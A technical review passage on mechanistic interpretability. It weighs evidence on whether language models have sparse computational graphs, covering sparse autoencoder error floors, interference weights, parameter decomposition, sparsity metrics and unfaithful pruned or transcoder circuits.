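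Some of these latents have an obvious reason to be dense. One group tracks how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which always matters for predicting the next token. Another group adjusts the confidence of the model's prediction without favouring any particular token.

Other latents seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and had a language model judge whether the new text fitted the latent's meaning. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

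A latent that tracks position could connect to almost everything on every token, but there may not be many like it. The proportions Sun and colleagues report imply about 120 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,000. At least 12 of them would be active on an average token, which is a sizeable share if only 50 or 100 latents are active in total. A researcher could describe a position latent once and treat it as known background. The latents that change meaning are a bigger problem for a readable graph, because they have no fixed label.

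### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

Better evidence that no sparse graph exists comes from what SAEs fail to reconstruct. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured how reconstruction error depends on n, the number of dictionary entries, the best fit at a given level of sparsity was

error = A · n^(−α) + B

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but B does not. They suggested that B might come from parts of the activations with a denser structure than SAE features.

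In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the original activations to the vector the SAE missed. The map explained about half of the missing vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The unexplained part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries got wider. New SAEs trained on this part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part. The unexplained part also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so the model seems to use it. Wider dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as narrow ones.

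The missing part may still have structure. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a few straight directions fit badly. If an SAE covers a circle using one direction at a time, doubling the number of directions halves the worst error. On a curved surface with ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many directions. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 directions would therefore reduce the error by only about a fifth, and a researcher could easily mistake this slow improvement for a floor on the error.

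Zaher and colleagues tested the idea on 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how fast SAE error fell with width better than the layer's depth alone did. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions controlled how quickly the error fell, and the curvature controlled how much remained at the largest width. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found in a related theoretical model that such surfaces can make an SAE use most of its entries for a few features, but it leaves open whether real SAEs do this.

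If curvature explains the error, a better graph would have nodes with several dimensions. It might have few edges, but a single number would no longer describe a node's activity.

### Many small effects

Computation can also be dense if a behaviour depends on a great many weak influences, such as the slightly helpful connections in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) examines how much of a larger model a faithful prediction requires. It describes a point at which the benefit of each further operation becomes diffuse, and most of those operations are in the later layers. It also finds that different models distribute their computation in very similar ways on similar inputs, so density may depend more on the text than on the architecture.

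The circuits that researchers find also depend on how finely they divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components vary little between inputs, but that different tasks share many components. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples of it. Preliminary results for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B resemble those for neurons. If each example of a task uses somewhat different neurons, the circuit for the whole task is larger than the circuit for any one example.

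Some behaviours do seem to be sparse in an unmodified network. Arora and colleagues found this for subject-verb agreement, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports other behaviours that are sparse in neurons. But agreement is a simple grammatical rule, and these results don't show that harder behaviours are sparse too. They also can't rule out thousands of small effects that a test of the main behaviour wouldn't detect.

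### A graph too large to read

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have given no insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption. They note that Google DeepMind had recently lowered the priority of this work. The lack of results is weak evidence about the networks themselves, because it could also come from poor tools or looking at the wrong units.

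Even a very sparse graph of a large network could be too big for a person to read. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features it computes. If each AND takes 29 bits and each weight stores 8, a model with 8 billion weights could compute up to about 2 billion ANDs. Each AND would have only two inputs, which is about as sparse as a graph can be, but a person reading one per second without a break would need about 70 years. Real models may be far below this limit. Adler and Shavit think large models use at least hundreds of millions of features, and reading even 100 million would take three years.

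Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour to produce very large circuits, and accept that some of it may "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit how far networks can be reverse-engineered. If a graph is very large but each node has a few meaningful inputs, AI systems could read it piece by piece, as they suggest, and a person could ask for only the part that bears on, say, deception. But this automation won't help if the pieces themselves have no simple description.

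### A sparse graph only in a different network

Gao and colleagues' sparse models are good evidence that simple tasks don't require dense computation, although these models need far more compute than dense ones. It is much less clear whether their circuits also describe dense models.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* argues that dense models often use overly distributed circuits, which further training should reorganise into simpler ones instead of preserving. After this training, GPT-2's circuits overlapped with the original ones by about 40% to 50%. On 300 passages of web text, the attention patterns overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A graph of the retrained model would therefore be a poor guide to the original.

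As evidence that dense and sparse models match more closely, Gao and colleagues report that both have difficulty predicting largely the same tokens. This would probably be true of any two decent language models, because some tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text however a model works. The bracket-counting mistakes that both models make are better evidence, but they cover only one behaviour.

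Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that a small amount of superposition across a few nodes is fundamentally useful to a network. If so, even training that strongly rewards sparse weights would either leave some of the computation entangled or reduce accuracy by removing the entanglement.

### What would tell the claims apart

If no sparse graph exists, the error should stop falling as researchers enlarge the graph, whatever kind of unit they try, including neurons, parameter components and curved features. The remaining error would also have to matter to the model's predictions. Before trusting such a result, researchers would need to check that the same method can recover a sparse graph when one exists.

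SAEs can fail this kind of check. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data made from known sparse features, some of which occurred only alongside others. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features, and their codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. Someone who saw only the learned codes would have wrongly concluded that the data were dense. The experiment covered only ten of 165 planned settings.

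If the graph is merely too large, the error should keep falling as researchers add nodes. In larger models, the number of nodes should grow, but the number of inputs each node needs should stay roughly constant. To test this, researchers could measure the inputs per node at a fixed accuracy in models of increasing size, using the same method for each.

If only a retrained network has a sparse graph, that network should predict text as well as the dense one, but its edges should not predict what happens inside the dense one. The edge-deletion test suggested earlier for Gao and colleagues' bridges would check this.

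## Whether sparsity on each input gives a sparse graph overall

The number of edges in a graph depends on which inputs it has to cover. Jacobian SAEs and attribution graphs count the connections that matter on one input, while weight-sparse transformers and Drori's masked transcoders remove connections on every input at once. A function with a sparse graph must have a sparse Jacobian on each input, but Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a function with a sparse Jacobian need not have a sparse graph. Two small functions show how this can happen.

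### Copying one of a thousand sources

Suppose a unit has 1,000 sources, x₁ to x₁₀₀₀, each between 0 and 1, and each source has a switch. On any input exactly one switch is 1 and the rest are 0. The unit copies the source whose switch is on:

y = ReLU(x₁ + s₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ + s₂ − 1) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀₀ + s₁₀₀₀ − 1)

If s₇ is on, the seventh term equals x₇ and the others are all 0, because no source is larger than 1. The derivative of y with respect to x₇ is 1, and its derivatives with respect to the other 999 sources are 0. So y is connected to one source on each input, but to all 1,000 sources across inputs. Deleting any of these connections makes y wrong whenever that source's switch is on.

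A weight-sparse network could compute the same function with units that are easier to read, but the whole graph would be slightly larger. If each unit may have at most ten sources, the network can select the value in three stages. First, 100 units each select from ten sources, then ten units each select from ten of those outputs, and finally one unit selects from the remaining ten. This takes 1,110 connections, not counting the switches, and only three of them carry the copied value on any input.

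This selector is still easy to explain, because all 1,000 connections do the same thing. The explanation would be much longer if the unit treated each source differently.

### A product that looks linear

Now let y = x₁x₂. If x₂ is fixed at 2, then y = 2x₁, and if x₂ is fixed at 0, then y = 0 for every x₁. Both are straight lines in x₁, but x₁ affects y only when x₂ is not 0.

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0, so a graph of derivatives has no edge from x₁. When both inputs are 0, the graph has no edges, although raising both to 1 would raise y to 1. When both are 1, the output is 1 and each input contributes 1, so the contributions add up to twice the output.

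Farnik and colleagues defended their use of derivatives by varying one input latent at a time, with the others fixed, and finding that the response was mostly linear. The product y = x₁x₂ would pass that test at every point. It would also pass their other test, which subtracts 1 from an input latent, because subtracting 1 from x₁ lowers y by exactly x₂, which equals the derivative. So these tests can't distinguish a layer that adds its input latents from one that multiplies them in pairs.

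The MLPs they studied are able to multiply. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that curves near zero, and four such neurons roughly compute a product when the inputs are small:

GELU(x₁ + x₂) + GELU(−x₁ − x₂) − GELU(x₁ − x₂) − GELU(x₂ − x₁) ≈ 3.2 x₁x₂

With both inputs at 0.2, the left side is 0.124 and the right side is 0.128. This calculation does not show whether Pythia uses its neurons this way.

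A researcher could find out by changing two latents together and calculating

interaction = y(x₁, x₂) − y(0, x₂) − y(x₁, 0) + y(0, 0)

For x₁ + x₂ this is always 0, and for the product at (1, 1) it is 1. With 32 active input latents there are 496 pairs for each output latent, so testing a random sample would be reasonable. The test should use the output latent's score before the k-sparse rule applies, because an output latent dropping out of the top k would look like an interaction.

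### Weights that hold on every prompt

Most evidence on the overall graph of a language model comes from transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can affect a later feature directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, or through other features in between. Only the direct effect, called the virtual weight, has the same strength on every prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a simple kind of *global weight*.

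One transcoder for an 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs. Only 88 features are active on an average token, and they form fewer than 4,000 pairs. The other pairs also have weights because of interference, and some of those weights are large. The graph of a single prompt includes only active features, so it never shows the weight between two features that never occur together.

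Olah and colleagues, in their note on interference weights, say that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. They think these weights may be the fundamental bottleneck for analysing a model over all inputs, and they define them in two ways:

- *By comparison with ideal weights.* Imagine training the connections between features directly, without squeezing them through the residual stream. Interference is the difference between the observed weight and the one this training would produce. If a weight of 0.5 would become 0.3, then 0.2 of it is interference.
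- *By effect on the loss.* Delete one weight and see whether the loss rises. If it doesn't, the whole weight counts as interference.

Neither definition is practical for a large transcoder. The first requires storing and training trillions of weights, and the second requires testing them one at a time. The adjustment described earlier, which favours connections between features that occur together, takes much less computation. But Ameisen and colleagues found that it also ranks some extremely small virtual weights near the top, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together, and a highly ranked connection may have little effect.

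The answer also depends on which inputs count as "all" inputs. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced. A graph without these weights might describe a model well on ordinary text but badly on text that an attacker wrote.

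In a one-layer model, researchers can test the weights much more thoroughly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores each of the 331 million virtual weights by its *effectiveness*, an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. The misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness raises the correct continuation, "E", to second place.

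Deleting the least effective 85% of the weights raises the loss by 0.1 and leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Each transcoder feature has a direct weight to each of the 4,096 output tokens, so if the deletions fell evenly, a feature would keep about 600 of these weights. The graph is sparse in percentage terms but still far too large to read.

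The count also depends on the researcher's threshold for calling a weight effective. Among the weights from "IN", effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. Strong weights can also cancel one another. One feature in this model responds to newlines, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position information from attention offsets these direct contributions, so the two add up to roughly a constant. A list of the feature's strongest inputs would therefore wrongly suggest that it tracks position.

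The overall graph is much easier to read on a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Most of the edges among the remaining features made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed "lookup" features that respond to combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and these feed features for the sum.

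This graph probably also contains selectors. Suppose there is one lookup feature for each unordered pair of final digits. The feature for sums ending in 5 then needs input from five lookup features (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8), but any one problem uses only one of them.

The lookup features exist because a transcoder feature's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If a feature fired on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, it would also have to fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its scores on the first two problems add up to the same total as its scores on the other two. So a single step can't detect "the sum is 5". Transcoders give combinations like the product above their own nodes, which keeps the edges simple but requires many more nodes.

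### Adding up explanations of single prompts

Researchers could avoid global weights by explaining many prompts one at a time and then merging the explanations. But an attribution graph leaves out the rule for calculating one node from another, so Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining attribution graphs is not the same as explaining the network's computational graph.

When a network computes the product x₁x₂, the graph for each input gives the contributions of x₁ and x₂ but not the rule that combines them. Both contributions are 2 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, and both are 3 when x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1. A researcher could collect thousands of these graphs and still have to guess that the rule is to multiply.

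The size of a contribution can also be badly wrong. Suppose an attention head scores two tokens 10 and 0, which gives the first token 99.995% of its attention. The derivative of that share with respect to the first token's score is about 0.00005, so multiplying it by the score of 10 gives a contribution of about 0.0005. But setting that score to 0 would cut the share to 50%.

VPD requires that unneeded subcomponents can be removed in any combination, partly to make merging safe. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine continuing to merge until the explanation covers the whole model.

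Robustness to removal makes it safe to combine explanations of different inputs, but it doesn't keep the total small. In the selector, if each source's copying step is a component, any input needs only one. The components for 1,000 inputs that select different sources can be merged without causing errors, because the unselected ones output 0, but the merged explanation has 1,000 components. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the total is 9,972 live subcomponents, compared with 205 for an average token.

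It is also unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to merge. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after about 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give at most about 11. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers will perform. This seems sensible, since a merged explanation uses one particular combination of subcomponents, and the worst combination an optimiser can find may never come up.

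Bushnaq and colleagues tested their graphs for single prompts less strictly than the decomposition itself. The optimiser could choose masks only for subcomponents that the model needed somewhere on the prompt in question. The rest received random masks, because with a single prompt the optimiser could otherwise exploit meaningless noise. Merging the graph for "The princess lost her crown" with the graph for closing an angle bracket would switch on subcomponents that had received only random masks. A direct test would run each prompt on the merged set and measure how much the prediction changes. Bushnaq and colleagues propose something similar for training, where the optimiser would concentrate on sums of the subcomponents needed on other texts in the same batch.

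Merging would still leave the interactions between subcomponents to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these may be simpler than the number of neurons suggests. If one MLP layer both looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and does modular addition on months, any interaction between the two would cause mistakes, so training should prevent it. This argument is plausible for unrelated mechanisms but much weaker for subcomponents that work together, where one may be useful because it controls whether another has any effect. Bushnaq and colleagues expect strong interactions within groups such as the subcomponents for closing brackets, and consider these manageable if the groups are small.

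Their crude interaction measure, which is high when two subcomponents feed the same neurons on the same tokens, could help find such cases. It should be high for a product in an MLP layer, because both factors have to reach the same neurons at the same time. But it will also be high for two subcomponents whose effects add up, if they share neurons that stay on throughout. The measure is therefore better for ruling out interactions than for confirming them.

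### Counting connections as inputs accumulate

To measure the difference between the two kinds of sparsity, a researcher could choose an output unit, find the few connections it needs on each token where it is active, and keep a running count of the distinct ones. A unit that always uses the same five inputs would reach 5 almost at once and stay there. If the selector chooses its sources at random, the expected count after n inputs is

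1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

which is about 95 after 100 inputs, 632 after 1,000 and 993 after 5,000. The count should run over tokens where the unit is active, because otherwise a rare unit would seem to have few connections just because it had few chances to use them.

Averages over a dataset are a poor substitute for graphs of individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues sum each edge between subcomponents over the training text, then divide by how often the source is needed and by the typical size of the target. They also compute a version with the target's absolute value, since positive and negative effects can cancel. But an edge that contributes 0.01 every time, like weak interference, has the same average as an edge that contributes 1 once in a hundred times, like a selector's connections.

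Noise could also keep the count rising indefinitely, because interference occasionally pushes an unimportant connection over the cutoff. To check for this, a researcher could delete every connection that had not appeared in, for example, the first million tokens, and run the model on new text. If the loss barely changed, the remaining connections would be enough, and counting them would give the number the unit needs overall. If the loss rose, the count would have missed connections that the model uses. Repeating the test in models of several sizes would also show whether the number of inputs per unit grows with the model.

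## Measuring sparsity against faithfulness

The running count of connections is one of several ways to score sparsity, and researchers who choose different ones can disagree about which of two methods is sparser. Four counts are common:

- *Active units* on a token, which researchers usually give for SAEs, transcoders and VPD.
- *Edges in a pruned circuit*, the main measure that Gao and colleagues use for weight-sparse transformers.
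- *The share of Jacobian entries above a threshold*, which Farnik and colleagues use for Jacobian SAEs.
- *Active parameters*, meaning all the numbers stored in the active units.

Suppose on one prompt an MLP layer passes on four facts about a sentence, such as whether its subject is plural. A coarse dictionary has four active features on each side of the layer, but their directions mix the four facts, so every output feature depends on every input feature. A fine dictionary splits each fact into two features, so eight are active on each side, and each output feature depends only on the corresponding input feature. Both dictionaries reconstruct the layer equally well. Each feature in either one is a list of 1,000 numbers.

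| Count | Coarse dictionary | Fine dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | 8 | 16 |
| Active parameters | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Edges | 16 | 8 |
| Share of Jacobian entries above the threshold | 16 of 16 (100%) | 8 of 64 (12.5%) |

The coarse dictionary is sparser by units and parameters, and the fine one is sparser by edges and Jacobian entries. Edges and Jacobian entries can also rank the two dictionaries differently. If every output feature in the fine dictionary depended on two more input features, that dictionary would have 24 edges, more than the coarse one, but its share of nonzero Jacobian entries would still be only 37.5%. This share is the number of edges divided by the number of possible pairs, so a method can lower it just by having more active features.

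When Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on their four-layer model, the units they were counting differed in size. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, and each MLP layer has two such matrices. A feature in an ordinary transcoder contains only 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers and covers the whole layer. A cross-layer transcoder feature that starts in the first layer contains 3,840 numbers but writes to all four layers. They therefore measured sparsity in three ways: active units per weight matrix or transcoder, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and active parameters. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity on all three measures.

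### Matching the loss first

A sparsity count means little without a measure of how much the sparse description explains, because deleting half of a circuit's edges halves its size however much the loss rises. A fair comparison therefore fixes the loss and compares sizes, or plots size against loss. Gao and colleagues found a 16-fold difference in circuit size between a dense and a sparse model that predict text about equally well, after pruning both to the same task loss.

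The comparison above favoured VPD because it scored predictions, which VPD is trained to reproduce and ordinary transcoders are not. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained transcoders to match the model's predictions in three ways: replacing one layer at a time, replacing all the layers but giving each transcoder the original activations, and letting each transcoder's errors pass on to the next. When they trained and evaluated the methods on a range of objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. They also report that the transcoders, unlike VPD, overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on. So VPD seems competitive with transcoders at a given sparsity, but its original lead came at least partly from the choice of objective.

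For a fair comparison, the replacement models' losses also have to match before pruning, because researchers often score a circuit relative to the replacement model that contains it. Suppose the original model favours the right answer by 4 points, one replacement also favours it by 4, and another by only 2. A circuit from the second replacement scores 100% once it favours the right answer by 2 points, which may take far fewer edges. Yan and colleagues, who factor weight matrices into sparse ones, therefore compared circuits only between replacements whose losses before pruning differed by at most 0.001. In their single-matrix tests, VPD could not get that close with its usual objective, so they used a variant that reconstructs the matrix's output instead.

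Allowing more active units can also raise a faithfulness score even when reconstruction is worse. The *replacement score* of an attribution graph is the share of influence on the prediction that runs from the prompt's tokens through features without passing through an error term. Zhuo and colleagues measured it for several cross-layer transcoders on the same 100 prompts. A JumpReLU version left 32% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained but scored 0.589, while a version with a fixed number of active features per layer left 28% unexplained and scored 0.577. The JumpReLU version had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the other, which gave the graph more feature paths to carry influence.

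### One decomposition, many losses

A decomposition's loss depends on what the researcher does with the units it marks as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated VPD in six ways, all of which left out the small difference between the subcomponents and the original weights. They also report the *pretraining compute recovered*, which is the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

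| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks on the unneeded ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Random masks probably do better than removing every unneeded subcomponent because, on average, they leave half of each one in place. The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 is much more serious when measured in training compute, because the original model had already reached 2.84 about a quarter of the way through its training.

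The 16-million-entry SAE recovered 10% of GPT-4's compute while replacing activations at a single layer, and VPD recovered 8% to 27% while replacing all the attention and MLP matrices. These results seem to favor VPD, but the comparison is loose because the percentage depends on how efficiently training compute lowered each model's loss, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, and their model is far smaller than GPT-4.

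The paper also warns that VPD could get almost perfect scores on two of these tests without capturing more of the model's computation. This could happen if the training loss included the reconstruction with importances as masks, or with every importance above 0 rounded up to 1. These tests are informative only because VPD doesn't train on them.

The adversarial test, in which an optimiser picks the worst masks it can find for a whole batch of texts, is the hardest to pass.

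| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 adversarial steps, the masked model still writes text that makes some sense. After 160, the divergence is more than twice what random guessing could give, so the model is confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust at about 20 steps and not at all robust at 160 or more. They don't aim for complete robustness, and nobody has worked out how many steps a good decomposition should survive, so an adversarial score means little without the number of steps.

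### What sufficiency and necessity tests miss

The two standard tests of a circuit, sufficiency and necessity, can mislead in different ways. A circuit can pass the sufficiency test even if the ablated parts matter but cancel one another out, or if its own nodes perform the task in a way that the intact model never uses. It can pass the necessity test just because it includes something the whole network needs, such as a unit that acts as a constant. A circuit that the model does use can fail the necessity test if a backup takes over. The whole network passes both tests, so they are useful only alongside a measure of circuit size.

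The results of both tests depend on the ablation method. For example, a unit might be 1 inside double-quoted strings and −1 inside single-quoted ones. Zero ablation sets it to 0, and so does mean ablation if the two kinds of string are equally common, although the unit might never be 0 inside a string. *Resampling* replaces its value with the one it has on another text, which keeps the value realistic. But replacing 1 with −1 inside a double-quoted string pushes the model towards the wrong quotation mark.

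Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 subcomponents to explain one pronoun under adversarial ablation, but only six when they removed everything unneeded at once. Yan and colleagues used mean ablation for their main results. To check their GPT-2 comparison, they switched to zero ablation and kept the same units in the same order. Their method still needed far fewer edges than a transcoder, which supports the comparison, but both ablations remove all the unselected units at once.

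### Circuits that the model does not use

Drori's post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives the best evidence that pruning can mislead. Drori trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of the SimpleStories dataset. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were wider and sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of the total.

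Drori pruned these models on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the two pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, so the main findings of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. But Drori also found four signs that the circuits were not what the models used to do the tasks.

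Pruning could find a circuit even for a nonsensical task. Drori tested it on predicting the word "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95% of the time, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model's weights never changed, but choosing which of thousands of nodes to keep is itself a form of training.

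The circuits also worked differently from the model. On the pronoun task, an attention head in the original model attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Some nodes changed meaning, including one that was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned one.

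The most serious problem appeared on new inputs. In the indirect object task, the model reads a sentence in which one person urges or hugs another, and has to refer back to the first person named with "him" or "her". Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman, which a circuit can solve by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second-widest sparse model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been tracking the first person. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many of them were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, so they were choosing the opposite of the second person's gender.

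In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap with other kinds of simplification. They used tools such as clustering to simplify transformers trained on bracket matching and code completion. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar inputs than on systematically different ones. In some cases the simplified version generalised better than the model it was supposed to explain.

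Normalisation also let pruned circuits score well without matching the original model's computation. Suppose the stream has length 10 before the final normalisation, with a component of 2 towards the right answer, so that the answer's share after normalisation is 0.2. If pruning leaves a stream of length 1 with a component of 0.5 towards the right answer, the share rises to 0.5, although the circuit contributes only a quarter as much. When Drori froze the normalisation factors at the original model's values, the circuits became much larger. The frozen version generalised better to same-gender sentences in one sparse model but worse in a narrower one.

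These results don't directly test the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori used zero ablation, which usually gave much smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. One commenter had generally found smaller circuits under mean ablation, so the effect depends on the setting. The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues also predicted mistakes in the unpruned model, a kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

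Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a bad idea, and suggests comparing dense and sparse models again with a method that finds faithful circuits. How to score faithfulness is not clear, though. Drori took the 20 or so nodes whose removal hurt task performance most and counted how many were in each circuit. All the circuits scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes had dense activations with no clear meaning, and may only have kept the other activations in their normal range.

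Another commenter reported similar problems when pruning graphs of parameter components, and proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, as in VPD. This should also remove the need to freeze the normalisation.

### Rewards for skipping steps

A search that keeps only what lowers the loss can distort a circuit, and so can a sparsity penalty in training. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the usual penalty rewards a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for leaving out intermediate steps. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where every input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

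e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer has one neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore computes the answer in two steps.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and none in the second layer. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs with a true answer, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected that one pair matched, and cancelled the outputs that should be zero. In this graph the intermediate results have no effect on the answer, but the real network cannot compute the answer without the second layer's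 neuron. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, found both steps.

The CLT lowers its penalty by using one feature to write to several layers, because the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate features, each writing with length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 9. A k-sparse rule limits only the number of active features, so the extra decoder directions add nothing to the count.

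Lange and colleagues looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. They also traced dozens of prompts through Gemma 2 2B. With a CLT, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the prediction, whereas with ordinary transcoders the contribution grew steadily with depth.

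Ordinary transcoders and the CLT can also support different accounts of the same prediction. When Gemma continues the MIT software licence with "sell", the ordinary transcoders have features for lists of present-tense verbs, which help to predict the word. These features were active on 11 of 20 other texts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT had no matching features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the true mechanism is unknown. The model might use a lookup table, in which case the ordinary transcoders would show structure that isn't in the model.

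An obvious fix is to penalise each decoder direction separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers is penalised as much as nine features that each write to one. One commenter tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Zhuo and colleagues offer some evidence that CLTs need not concentrate their active features in the first layers. Their CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B could divide 360 active features per token among the layers as training favoured, and most of layers 10 to 22 got between 12 and 14 each. But the last layer got fewer than one, and layer 3 got 13.8 although it was easy to reconstruct, which they consider consistent with the criticism. The spread of active features is also weak evidence of whether each one matches a step in the model.

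Another commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test of the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, if a is 3, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the original network outputs 2, but a lookup table fitted to 16 cases might not. Lange liked the idea but thought faithfulness required more, because two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. A CLT that described the wrong procedure would pass every test of its outputs but still mislead someone who wanted to know how the model reached its answer.

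## Tests on toy models with known mechanisms

Lange and colleagues could tell that their transcoder had skipped a step because they had built the XOR network by hand. Nobody knows the true graph of a language model, so researchers rely on loss and ablation scores, but a wrong graph can also score well. A *toy model* is a small network that performs an artificial task by a mechanism the researchers believe they know, so they can check whether a method recovers that mechanism from the network alone.

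Most of these tests come from the developers of parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced APD and tried it on three toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) repeated the tests with SPD and added two harder models.

### Features in superposition

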